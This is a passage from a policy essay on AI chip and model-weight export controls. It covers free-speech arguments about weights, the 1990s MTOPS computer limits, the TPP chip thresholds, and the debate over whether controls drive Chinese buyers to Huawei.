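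Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. A ban on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, much as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even though they don't read its code. He thinks this seldom matters, because most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That answer works for someone who wants help with an essay, but not for a researcher who studies how a model represents ideas, needs the weights to do so, and publishes findings based on them. Rozenshtein considers the comparison with scientific data and replies that people mainly use weights to run models. The Mozilla comment's strongest argument is therefore the one about science, and a rule that let researchers share weights among themselves would address much of Mozilla's concern.

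A newer case offers a closer comparison to model weights than encryption does. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that a 3D printer can use to make a working pistol, and New Jersey made it a crime to send them to unlicensed residents. On February 12, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the company's lawsuit. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for the court that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company had not explained what its files expressed and had declined a chance to add the details. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), the court also set out five factors for deciding when code counts as speech.

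Some of the company's files go straight into a printer, much as weights go straight into a computer that runs a model. A developer who wanted to publish weights would therefore have to show what they communicate, and to whom. But the court ruled only that the company had failed to show that the First Amendment covered its gun files, not that the files fell outside it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision improved technology companies' chances, if they can persuade judges that their code is expressive. The ruling binds federal courts in only a few states, and in August the company asked the Supreme Court to review it (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026).

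Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, suggests a way to argue that a model is expressive even if nobody can read its weights. In 2023 the Supreme Court treated a designer's wedding websites as "pure speech" because they would contain original words and images. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution of values, so one could say that the company, like the designer, is expressing a message through its product. This argument would help a developer most if the government tried to dictate a model's values, and less against a rule that applied to any model able to break into computers, whatever its values.

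In August 2026 Anthropic won a free-speech ruling that left open whether AI models are speech. Tech Brew's *Anthropic fought the US government and won* reports that a California judge found the Pentagon had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government. The ruling protects what Anthropic says about its models.

Even if a court ruled that weights are speech, it could still uphold a control on them. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unscrambling DVDs was speech, and still upheld an order against distributing it. The order targeted what the program did, and any effect on the ideas in it was incidental. A government could defend a limit on weights in the same way, but it would have to show that the danger was real and that the limit was no broader than necessary. That would have been hard to show for an order that cut off every foreigner because of a weakness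 that other models shared.

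## Whether a performance limit can separate dangerous chips from ordinary ones

Since 2022 the United States has mainly used performance limits to decide which chips need an export licence, so a data-centre chip above a certain speed needs one to go to China. In the 1990s it controlled whole computers in much the same way, and had to keep raising the limit. Those controls are the closest precedent for today's chip rules because they involved hardware, the same government department and many of the same worries.

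### The limits of the 1990s

In 1991 the Commerce Department began rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rating was theoretical because manufacturers calculated it from the processor's design, mostly its clock speed, instead of timing the machine on real work.

Officials worried most about nuclear weapons. A fast computer does little to help a country build its first bomb. Americans designed theirs with slide rules, and the Energy Department thought personal computers were adequate for simple designs, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. But a country that has already tested weapons can use its data to simulate explosions instead of conducting more tests, and simulations are harder for other governments to detect. The Energy Department expected fast computers to help China's programme most, especially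 if a treaty banned testing. The limits were therefore meant to slow the improvement of weapons, much as encryption rules in the same years were meant to slow the spread of strong encryption.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the limits. The table shows the rating above which a civilian buyer in China or Russia needed a licence.

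| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1996, military buyers in these countries faced a lower limit, which began at 2,000 MTOPS. The government dropped the distinction between military and civilian buyers in October 2000 (Federal Register, 2000). The distinction had always depended on knowing who the buyer was, and 17 American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without licences. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

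GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the performance limit went through seven revisions in eight years and rose nearly a thousandfold. That is equivalent to doubling about every ten months.

### What overtook the limits

The pressure to raise the civilian limit came from business servers, which contain several processors. In August 2000, officials expected an eight-processor server rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. The usual explanation is instead that ordinary computers caught up. Clinton (1999), in *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*, said that an inexpensive desktop could by then do the work of a supercomputer that had once filled a room. But the desktops of 1999 were still well below the limit, and the Arms Control Association put a Pentium III machine at about 1,300 MTOPS.

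The last increase came before computers near the new limit were widely available. In December 2001 the administration told Congress that ten companies would soon sell servers approaching 190,000 MTOPS. Officials had relied on what the industry told them, and when GAO contacted all ten companies the following spring, it found that only Unisys was making one. The old limit was not blocking much trade either, since in 2001 Commerce received 16 applications to export computers rated at 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15.

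Officials did not claim that computers below each new limit were harmless. In its fact sheet *Export Controls on Computers* (1999), the White House admitted that there was "no definitive line" between militarily useful computers and the rest. Officials raised the limit because they thought machines sold by the thousand were impossible to control. Defense Department officials later told GAO that the market had determined the figure of 190,000 MTOPS, although computers at or below that level met 98% of their department's military needs. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency had concluded in 2001 that even 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's weapon designers.

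So the limits rose because enforcing them became harder or more expensive, even though the danger they addressed remained. Congress had required the administration to assess how each increase would affect national security, but GAO repeatedly complained that the administration had not done so. It is therefore hard to say how much the limits slowed anyone's weapons programme, or how much the increases helped one.

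### The Power Mac G4

Apple introduced the Power Mac G4 on August 31, 1999. Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"* recalls Steve Jobs announcing that the computer was "so fast that it is classified as a supercomputer" by the government, and that there were more than 50 countries to which Apple could not export it. A television advertisement showed the computer surrounded by tanks. The story has become exaggerated since, and Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* says that the Pentagon banned the sales.

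The Commerce Department administered the rule, which covered dual-use goods, and nobody had classified the G4 as a weapon. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* rates the 450-megahertz model at 2,775 MTOPS but gives no source. If that figure is right, the G4 was far below the civilian limit. That limit had been 7,000 MTOPS since 1996, and a rule in the Federal Register (1999) raised it to 12,300 four weeks before the G4's launch.

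The G4 was above a different limit. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government ten days before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. An official could then object and require a licence. A company selling a mainframe to an airline can easily wait ten days, but a shop can't file a notice for every customer. MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) quotes an Associated Press report that Apple couldn't market the G4 in those countries until January 2000. Jobs was roughly right about the effect on Apple, though "prohibited" was too strong a word for the law.

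President Clinton had already announced in July that the notification level would rise to 6,500 MTOPS. The same law made him wait six months for Congress to review the change, and Apple launched the G4 during the wait. The case is good evidence that a limit can catch consumer products if the government revises it too slowly. Officials had decided to exempt computers of that speed before Apple began selling the G4, so the case doesn't show that they thought a home computer was dangerous.

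### The PlayStation 2

Japan restricted exports of Sony's games console under rules that were not based on MTOPS. Quang Hong, an editor at a games-industry website, reported that the trade ministry first restricted exports in March 2000 because the console used encryption. In April it added a second reason, that someone might adapt the components for weapons. Japan required a licence for any shipment of possible military technology worth more than about $472, so a shipment of just two consoles needed a licence.

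The worry was that the PlayStation2 processed images well enough to help guide a missile using a camera in its nose. Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* reported penalties of up to five years in prison, but said Sony expected to get its permit. Sony had already sold 1.4 million consoles in Japan. The ministry soon simplified the procedure, and the trade minister explained that the console was "after all, a general-purpose product", according to DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?*.

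Sony needed permission to export the console and got an easier procedure within weeks, though people often retell this as a ban. The minister's argument rested on the number of consoles sold. Once a company has sold more than a million of something in shops, licensing each shipment abroad does little to keep it from a foreign army, which can send someone to buy a few. His explanation doesn't show that the console was useless in a missile, and a product can be both general-purpose and militarily useful.

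### Many small machines instead of one large one

Computers were getting faster, and universities and companies had also learned to link ordinary ones into clusters that worked on one task. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had built clusters from readily available parts rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. It includes a photograph of a cluster in India, one of the restricted countries. GAO called the controls ineffective because of such clusters. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

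Livermore estimated that linking the machines into a cluster added only 10 to 30% to their cost. But a cluster reached at most about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel computers, and it was harder to operate than to build. Some problems don't divide into parts that separate machines can work on at once, and some battlefield tasks need an answer faster than a cluster can produce it. In 2001 the Defense Department concluded that a cluster was no real substitute for a high-performance computer, while the State Department thought that clusters had made the controls unworkable. Both had a point, because clusters gave other countries a good deal of computing power, but a limit could still deny them machines for problems that clusters handled badly.

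Commerce's advisers looked at several replacements for MTOPS, including a simple count of processors, but none solved the problem. In 2006 the government adopted a new measure, adjusted peak performance. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the measure was meant to single out high-end proprietary systems, which clusters could not easily replace. These systems typically used vector processors, and the formula gave those three times as much weight as ordinary ones. This made the gap between controlled and consumer machines much wider. In Apple's *Export Compliance* list from that November, its fastest computers rated 0.0576 on the new scale, about a thirteenth of the 0.75 limit. A rule can therefore avoid covering consumer products for longer if it measures something they lack.

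### Total processing performance

The main measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP). To calculate it, take the number of operations a chip can perform in a second, in trillions, and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A chip can usually do twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, because 8-bit numbers are half as long. Multiplying the operation count by the bit length cancels this out, so a company can't change a chip's score by choosing a different number format. The rule uses the highest score the chip reaches in any mode.

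The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* introduced the measure in October 2023. The 2022 rule it replaced covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded to that rule by making versions of its chips for China with slower connections. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the bureau then dropped the connection test.

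The 2023 rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several small ones, each under the limit. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the change as a way to prevent this, so its authors had seen the weakness that clusters exposed in the 1990s. Export Compliance Daily sets out the thresholds, which come to this for data-centre chips:

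- **Stricter category:** a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Less strict category:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. At or above that level, the exporter may be able to notify the bureau instead of applying for a full licence, much as Apple could in 1999.

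The government has changed the rules several times since. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the entry for AI chips. In January 2026 the bureau also began to consider applications to sell chips to China if their TPP was below 21,000 and their memory was not too fast. This change made Nvidia's H200 eligible for consideration, although its TPP is more than three times the level that put a chip in the stricter category in 2023.

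### A gaming card on the wrong side of the line

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, which went on sale in October 2022, was then the fastest graphics card for home use. It can do about 330.3 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285 (330.3 × 16), 10% over the limit of 4,800.

At the end of 2023 Nvidia announced a version for China, the RTX 4090 D. It had 14,592 of the small processing units that Nvidia calls cores, down from 16,384 in the original. With 11% fewer cores running at the same speed, its TPP is about 4,707, which is 2% below the limit. Both cards use a chip of about 609 square millimetres, so the Chinese version has a density of about 7.7. That would have put it in the stricter category if Nvidia had marketed it for data centres instead of gaming.

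A chip's TPP is a poor measure of how useful it is in a data centre. The table compares the two gaming cards with the H100 and with the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay under the 2023 limits.

| | TPP | Memory | Memory speed, per second | Connection to other chips, per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1.0 TB | 64 GB |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 24 GB | 1.0 TB | 64 GB |
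| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB | 900 GB |
| H100 | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB | 900 GB |

The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has more than twice the TPP of the H20. But a large model needs a lot of memory, and running one often depends more on how fast the chip can read that memory than on how fast it calculates. The H20 is therefore much better than the RTX 4090 for running large models, and its memory is even better than the H100's. TPP, like MTOPS, measures arithmetic, so a chip designer who knows the limit will improve the features that TPP doesn't measure.

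### How far the comparison holds

Ordinary products are getting faster, as the RTX 4090 shows, and developers routinely combine many chips. The same two causes undermined the old MTOPS limits, so a single fixed performance limit for AI chips will probably become outdated too.

But the second cause is weaker than it was. Ordinary office networks were fast enough for many clusters in 2000, but they are far too slow for training an advanced model. A rule that took account of connections and memory could restrict the H20 without restricting the RTX 4090, which no rule based only on processing speed can do. In April 2025, the government required licences for the H20 because of its memory and connection speeds.

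A more precise rule isn't always more effective. The 2022 limit on connection speed was quite precise, but Nvidia got under it by slowing its chips' connections. If a chip needs a licence only when it exceeds every limit, its maker can avoid the requirement by staying below one of them. If exceeding any single limit is enough, the rule is harder to avoid but covers more harmless products. Modifications can also narrow the gap between gaming cards and data-centre chips. Workshops in China have moved the chips from RTX 4090 cards onto boards that fit into servers, some with twice the memory.

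The number of buyers matters too. A 1995 Stanford University study, which the Clinton administration used to set its limits, suggested that machines become hard to track once a company has sold between 200 and several thousand. Nvidia's data-centre chips, which sell by the million, would be impossible to control by that standard, but most of them go in large orders to a limited number of cloud companies and developers. Officials can track one customer who buys 50,000 chips much more easily than 50,000 customers who buy one each.

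A rule can also limit the total performance of the chips each buyer gets. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have let buyers in most countries import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a full licence. The Trump administration dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply. Buyers can't get around such a limit by building clusters from smaller chips, because the chips' total performance still counts, but a smuggler can still evade it by splitting an order among several companies.

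### How often to revise a limit

In 1997 a group of government, industry and academic specialists advised the United States to reconsider every two years how it measured computer performance. In 1999 President Clinton asked to receive recommendations on the limits every six months.

The TPP of Nvidia's fastest gaming card rose from about 2,300 in 2020 to 5,300 in 2022 and 6,700 in early 2025, doubling in a little under three years. If the government set the limit for consumer chips at twice the TPP of the best card on sale, new cards would reach it in a little under three years at that pace. They would reach a limit 40% above the best card in about a year and a half. A yearly review, with power to act between reviews, should therefore be enough to keep gaming cards out of the rule. The six-month wait that delayed Apple would matter less at this pace, but it could still hold up a new card.

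Regulators need to respond faster when companies design new chips to fit under a limit. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI, she would control it the next day. Nvidia began selling such a chip, the H20, in China in early 2024, but the government did not require licences for it until April 2025.

Some of this could be automatic. In 2000 GAO described a proposal from Sandia, another weapons laboratory, to set the limit at a multiple of the speed of processors then in mass production, so that it would rise without a new decision each time. A government official objected that such a rule would not be based on national security. The objection is serious for AI, because a limit meant to withhold a particular ability would have to fall as methods improve, while the rule would raise it as consumer processors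 got faster. An automatic increase makes sense for the exemption that protects gaming cards. For data-centre chips, officials would have to work out at each review what a buyer could do with the number of chips it could get, an assessment GAO repeatedly requested and never received.

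## Whether export controls push buyers to rival suppliers

When the government refuses a licence for a chip, the buyer may go without it, get it another way, or buy from a different supplier. Jensen Huang thinks Chinese companies will switch suppliers and be hard to win back. He and Dwarkesh Patel argued about this in an April 2026 interview, comparing chips with cars, phones and computer processors.

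Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent cars and phones in China for years without locking customers in, and that Chinese companies now make strong competitors to both. He saw no reason why selling Nvidia chips there would be different. "We are not a car," Huang replied. A driver can easily change brands, but a developer who has written software for one kind of chip has to rework it for another. Huang cited x86 and ARM, the two main families of computer processor, as examples of platforms that are hard to replace.

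### Cars, phones and processors

Each man used the buyers of a familiar product to predict how loyal China's AI developers would be. Both comparisons depend on how hard it is to switch suppliers. If switching is easy, selling chips to China now wins no lasting loyalty, but if it is hard, a buyer forced to switch may never return.

Patel's two examples differ in how much software an owner would miss after switching brands. A car has little such software. An iPhone runs a whole platform of apps, but the most important one in China, WeChat, also works on other phones, so Chinese customers can leave Apple more easily than Americans can.

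Huawei's phones are a closer test, because an American control forced the change. In 2019 the US government restricted American companies from supplying Huawei, and its new phones lost Google's apps. Most of its customers abroad switched to other brands. In China, which already blocked Google's services, Huawei recovered, and by early 2024 its own operating system had overtaken Apple's there. This supports Huang in two ways, since foreign customers stayed with Google for its software and the restriction helped create a rival platform. But that platform has had little success outside China.

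The processors in Huang's example are easier to switch away from than he suggested. Apple moved its Mac computers to x86 in 2006 and began moving them to ARM in 2020, using translation software to keep old programs running. Microsoft has offered Windows on ARM since 2012, yet most Windows computers still use x86, because Microsoft had to persuade thousands of other companies to adapt their programs. Switching is easier for a company that controls its own software, as the largest AI developers do.

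### What it costs an AI developer to switch

Most software for Nvidia's chips relies on CUDA, the company's programming platform. Moving to another chip means rewriting or replacing the parts that depend on CUDA, then finding out why the new version is slow or gives wrong answers. The work costs about the same whether the developer has a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. If it costs *F*, and the other chip saves *s* dollars for each of the *n* chips a developer needs, switching pays when:

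*n* × *s* > *F*

Suppose switching suppliers costs $100 million and saves $5,000 a chip. A developer would break even at 20,000 chips. A university with 500 chips would save only $2.5 million, so it should keep its current supplier. These figures are invented, but they show how Huang and Patel could both be right about different customers.

Large developers do switch chips. Patel noted that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and that five customers account for 60% of Nvidia's revenue. Huang answered that "a lot of work has to go into it to change" and that developers elsewhere would want a model that runs well without that work.

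Alibaba and other big Chinese companies are on the same side of this line as Anthropic. A control can force them to pay for the switch even if Nvidia's chips would have been the better buy. Afterwards they have software for both kinds of chip, so they are no longer tied to Nvidia or newly tied to Huawei. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model. That could loosen the tie further, because a model that runs on every kind of chip doesn't lock its users in to one supplier.

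Huang was more worried that Chinese companies, which publish many of the best open-weight models, would then tune them for Huawei's chips, and that a developer in Africa or the Middle East might buy those chips to run them. Patel thought Nvidia's engineers could adapt such models to Nvidia's chips. Huawei would also need chips to sell abroad to win these buyers.

### Nvidia's share before and after

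Huang has said that Nvidia had "about 95% market share" in China before the controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The later figures come from the research firm IDC. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives those for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives those for early 2026.

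| | Nvidia | Huawei | All Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | About 95%, according to Huang | Not given | Not given |
| 2025 | 55% (2.2 million chips) | 20% (812,000) | 41% |
| January to June 2026 | 34% (678,000) | 28% (572,000) | At least 47% |

Nvidia's shipments in the first half of 2026 were 44% lower than a year earlier, a drop of about 530,000 chips. Huawei's rose by at most 270,000. Even if one Huawei chip is counted as equal to one Nvidia chip, Huawei replaced at most about half of what Nvidia lost, and other Chinese makers supplied some of the rest.

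Estimates of Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market are uncertain. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports IDC's figure of 34%, but notes that IDC did not say which Nvidia products it had counted, or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* put the share at zero. Both figures could be right only if they count different things, such as all Nvidia chips reaching China and Nvidia's own new sales there.

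Chinese developers also seem to switch suppliers more readily for some kinds of work than for others. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found that Nvidia's chips are still ahead for training the most advanced models. That fits the switching-cost argument, because training a model uses more of the software that Nvidia has spent years refining than running a finished one does.

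### What Beijing would have done anyway

China wanted its own chips long before the United States introduced broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. Tesla's history suggests that Chinese suppliers might have come to dominate China's chip market even without controls. The United States did not stop Tesla from selling cars in China, but Chinese carmakers, with years of government support, came to dominate that market anyway. Patel's example is therefore better evidence about Chinese industrial policy than about buyers' loyalty.

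But if Huang's 95% is roughly right, eight years of that policy had barely reduced Nvidia's share. Chinese companies preferred the better chip when they could buy it. Washington probably caused much of the first part of Nvidia's decline by limiting the company to weaker versions of its chips and, in April 2025, requiring licences even for the H20.

The cause of the latest part of the shift is harder to identify. ABC News reports that Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips by the time President Trump agreed to sales of the H200. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) adds that companies needed approval to import Nvidia chips that American rules allowed. Forkast reports that the American licences also carried six conditions, including independent laboratory reviews and limits on shipments, that made the business unattractive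 for Nvidia.

Beijing's pressure may be partly a result of the controls, since a supplier that has cut a country off once can do so again. No one can rerun the past four years to separate the two causes. The H200 case shows that removing an American restriction now would not restore the old market, because Beijing can keep its own restrictions.

### Comparable quality and sufficient quantity

American export regulations set two conditions for foreign availability, the argument that software companies made in the 1990s. The foreign item must be of comparable quality, and there must be enough of it to make the control ineffective. Huawei comes much closer to meeting the quality condition than the quantity condition.

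Tom's Hardware places Huawei's Ascend 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking many chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips but uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. The extra power use matters less in China, where Huang says electricity is plentiful.

Forecasts of Huawei's progress are partly out of date. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued that a country needs both good chips and very large numbers of them. According to TrendForce's summary, the report expected no Huawei chip to beat the H200 until the Ascend 960 in late 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought the launch of that chip's training version forward by three quarters. But a Taiwanese report, 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026), notes that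 the largest system Huawei announced for it will link 4,096 chips, down from a planned 15,488.

The council's estimates of quantity have held up better. It assumed Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and two million in 2026, which it considered generous. IDC counted almost exactly 800,000 for 2025, but its figure for the first half of 2026 is well behind the pace for two million. Even two million would give Huawei only about 4% of Nvidia's computing power, and Epoch AI independently estimates less. Huawei's 28% is its share of chips shipped in China, and Nvidia sells most of its chips elsewhere.

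According to Epoch AI, Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. The United States restricts exports of both that memory and the machines that make it. ChinaTalk argues that controls on chipmaking tools therefore matter more than the argument over Nvidia's sales. Controls on finished chips give Huawei customers, but they can quickly build it up as a rival only if the controls on tools and memory fail to keep it from supplying those customers.

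So far Huawei can't supply every buyer that loses access to Nvidia's chips. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, admitted in September that it could barely meet demand inside China and could not expand abroad in the near term, 三立新聞網 reported. A company in Malaysia that is cut off from Nvidia this year is therefore unlikely to be able to switch to Huawei.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Some Chinese buyers have kept using Nvidia's chips without Washington's permission. The scandal of November 2026 concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025. Megaspeed may have diverted billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Tatlow (2026), in *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer*. The company denies wrongdoing. Estimates of how many chips smugglers have moved vary very widely, and the scandal has not narrowed them.

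McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says that senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips Megaspeed had received but never got a number. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, then won a commitment from Alibaba and raised billions to buy chips. It reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after June 2025. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

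Chinese companies could also rent computing legally, which was possibly more important. A Wall Street Journal investigation, cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, found that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. The November 2026 licence rule was meant to stop this.

These leaks weaken both the controls and Huang's prediction, because companies that smuggle or rent Nvidia's chips still write software for them. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that data centres built on smuggled chips would fail without Nvidia's support. If he is right, smuggling will do less than renting did to keep buyers with Nvidia. Better enforcement, perhaps with checks on where chips are, would keep more computing power from Chinese developers but give them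 a stronger reason to switch to rival suppliers. The evidence up to mid-2026 comes from controls with large gaps, so it can't show how fast buyers would switch if those gaps closed.

### Lost encryption sales in the 1990s

American software companies made the same argument about encryption that Huang makes about chips. In 1995 a group of computer company executives warned that export controls could cost the industry as much as $60 billion in sales by 2000. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that the controls would cost the economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years.

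Researchers who looked for losses already visible found much less. The National Research Council's 1996 report gave a few hundred million dollars a year as a plausible minimum for the market the controls affected. In a study that year, the Commerce Department and the NSA concluded that the effect on sales of general-purpose software was probably negligible, because few customers chose a word processor for its encryption. The larger estimates were based on the assumption that a customer who wanted strong encryption would buy the whole computer system from a foreign company. They were also forecasts for a time when online trade would make encryption matter more, and the government relaxed the rules before anyone could fully test the forecasts.

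The controls did create foreign rivals. The German company Brokat sold banks a 128-bit add-on that made up for the weak encryption in American export browsers, and it grew to employ hundreds of people. It became insolvent in 2001, after the controls had ended and the dot-com boom had collapsed. The crash and some expensive acquisitions were probably the main causes, but Brokat had also lost the advantage that American law gave it. Customers could easily drop an add-on once ordinary browsers did the same job. This supports Huang's view that it matters how hard it is to switch, but it also shows that a rival that grows because of export controls doesn't necessarily keep its customers.

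### American satellites after 1999

Communications satellites are a stronger precedent for Huang's view. In 1995 and 1996, Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed, and American companies helped investigate the accidents. Congress feared that China had learned how to improve its missiles. It moved commercial satellites to the Munitions List, and from March 1999 exporters needed a State Department licence even to sell to allies.

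American companies' share of world revenue from making satellites fell from more than 60% in the late 1990s to about 40% by the mid-2000s. Alcatel, a French company, designed satellites without export-controlled American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one in 2005. In a government survey, American space companies blamed the controls for about $2.4 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006.

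The dispute is about how much of the decline the rules caused. The telecommunications crash cut orders at about the same time, a weak euro made European satellites cheaper, and European manufacturers had merged into stronger companies. Only a few dozen large satellites were sold in a good year, so a few orders could change market shares a lot. The widely quoted fall from 73% to 25%, reported by an aerospace trade association, is measured from 1995, four years before the law changed. The companies in the survey also had an interest in blaming the rules.

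Still, many buyers complained that licences took months and might not come. Satellite operators had nothing like CUDA tying them to American suppliers, so uncertainty alone could lead them to order from Europe next time. The customers most likely to leave were in friendly countries, which the law was not aimed at. A law signed in January 2013 let the government loosen the rules but kept the ban on sales to China.

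The November 2026 rule creates similar uncertainty for chip buyers in Malaysia and the other countries it added. But European manufacturers could take the satellite orders in 1999, whereas Huawei can't yet take many chip orders outside China. If Huawei's supply shortage ends while licences are still slow, the satellite comparison will become much stronger.

Alcatel's satellites also show how hard it can be to avoid American parts. In 2013 the State Department penalised an American supplier whose controlled components were in them, and Alcatel's successor stopped selling the line.

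Huang cited a different precedent, saying that policies like Patel's had driven the American telecommunications industry out of most of the world, but he did not say which policies he meant. Lucent and Motorola, the leading American makers of network equipment, also suffered from the crash, their own mistakes and competition from Europe and China. Huang would need much more evidence to show that policy was responsible.

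### A lost market or a few years' delay

In November 2026 Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, made the general case against the controls in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. He argues that AI is an information system with mostly civilian uses rather than a weapon, and that its development is a continuing process with no finish line. He thinks American companies came to lead the digital economy by competing in open markets. In his view, the controls can't work without spreading to ever more of that economy through extensions like the rule on rented chips.

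Mueller's best point is that Chinese companies' preference for Nvidia's chips got in the way of Beijing's plans for self-sufficiency, and Washington removed that conflict by cutting the companies off. He also stresses that Beijing discourages purchases from Nvidia and launched a $47 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024. These facts support his argument less than he suggests, because they give China reasons to build a rival whatever Washington does.

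Selling chips to China also preserves American leverage, because the United States could threaten to cut off supply in a later crisis as long as China depended on Nvidia instead of its own chips. Supporters of controls can answer that this leverage has little value if the United States never uses it, and that the Chinese government has seen the danger and is already reducing its dependence.

Patel's case for delay doesn't require the controls to stop Huawei. He accepted that China would eventually be able to make enough chips, but thought defenders needed the next few years to prepare. Huawei's shortages strengthen this argument, because Huawei can't fully replace the Nvidia chips that China goes without in 2026. The delay may still be short for any particular ability, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones.

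Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion. Nvidia loses less than that while demand elsewhere exceeds what it can make, because it can sell many of the same chips to other customers. The larger loss would come later, if Huawei used its protected home market to become a serious exporter. The two sides are therefore weighing a danger in the next few years against a loss that would mostly come after those years. When Patel called these years critical, Huang replied that this made it more important for the world's models to run on American technology. Patel asked how that would prevent an attack, and Huang conceded there was "no guarantee either way".

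## Whether policy should be argued from analogies at all

Jensen Huang and Dwarkesh Patel's dispute over cars, phones and processors depended largely on facts about chips, such as how much fast memory Huawei could get. So one could reasonably ask why anyone should use comparisons instead of arguing directly from the facts.

### Arguing from the facts alone

The American judge Richard Posner took this view of law. He thought a resemblance between cases might give a judge an idea, but that a ruling needed a better justification, such as the rule's practical effects. John Norton's view that a good analogy rests on a fact true of both cases suggests the same conclusion.

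Courts have made expensive mistakes by reasoning from analogies. In 1889 Pennsylvania's supreme court likened underground oil and gas to wild animals, because they can move from one person's land to another's. A hunter owns the animal he catches, so a landowner owned whatever came up his well, even if it had flowed from under a neighbour's field. Landowners hurried to drill before their neighbours emptied the shared pool. They drilled far more wells than they needed and released the underground pressure too fast, which left much of the oil trapped, and states eventually had to limit drilling. A judge could have predicted this by asking how landowners would respond to the rule.

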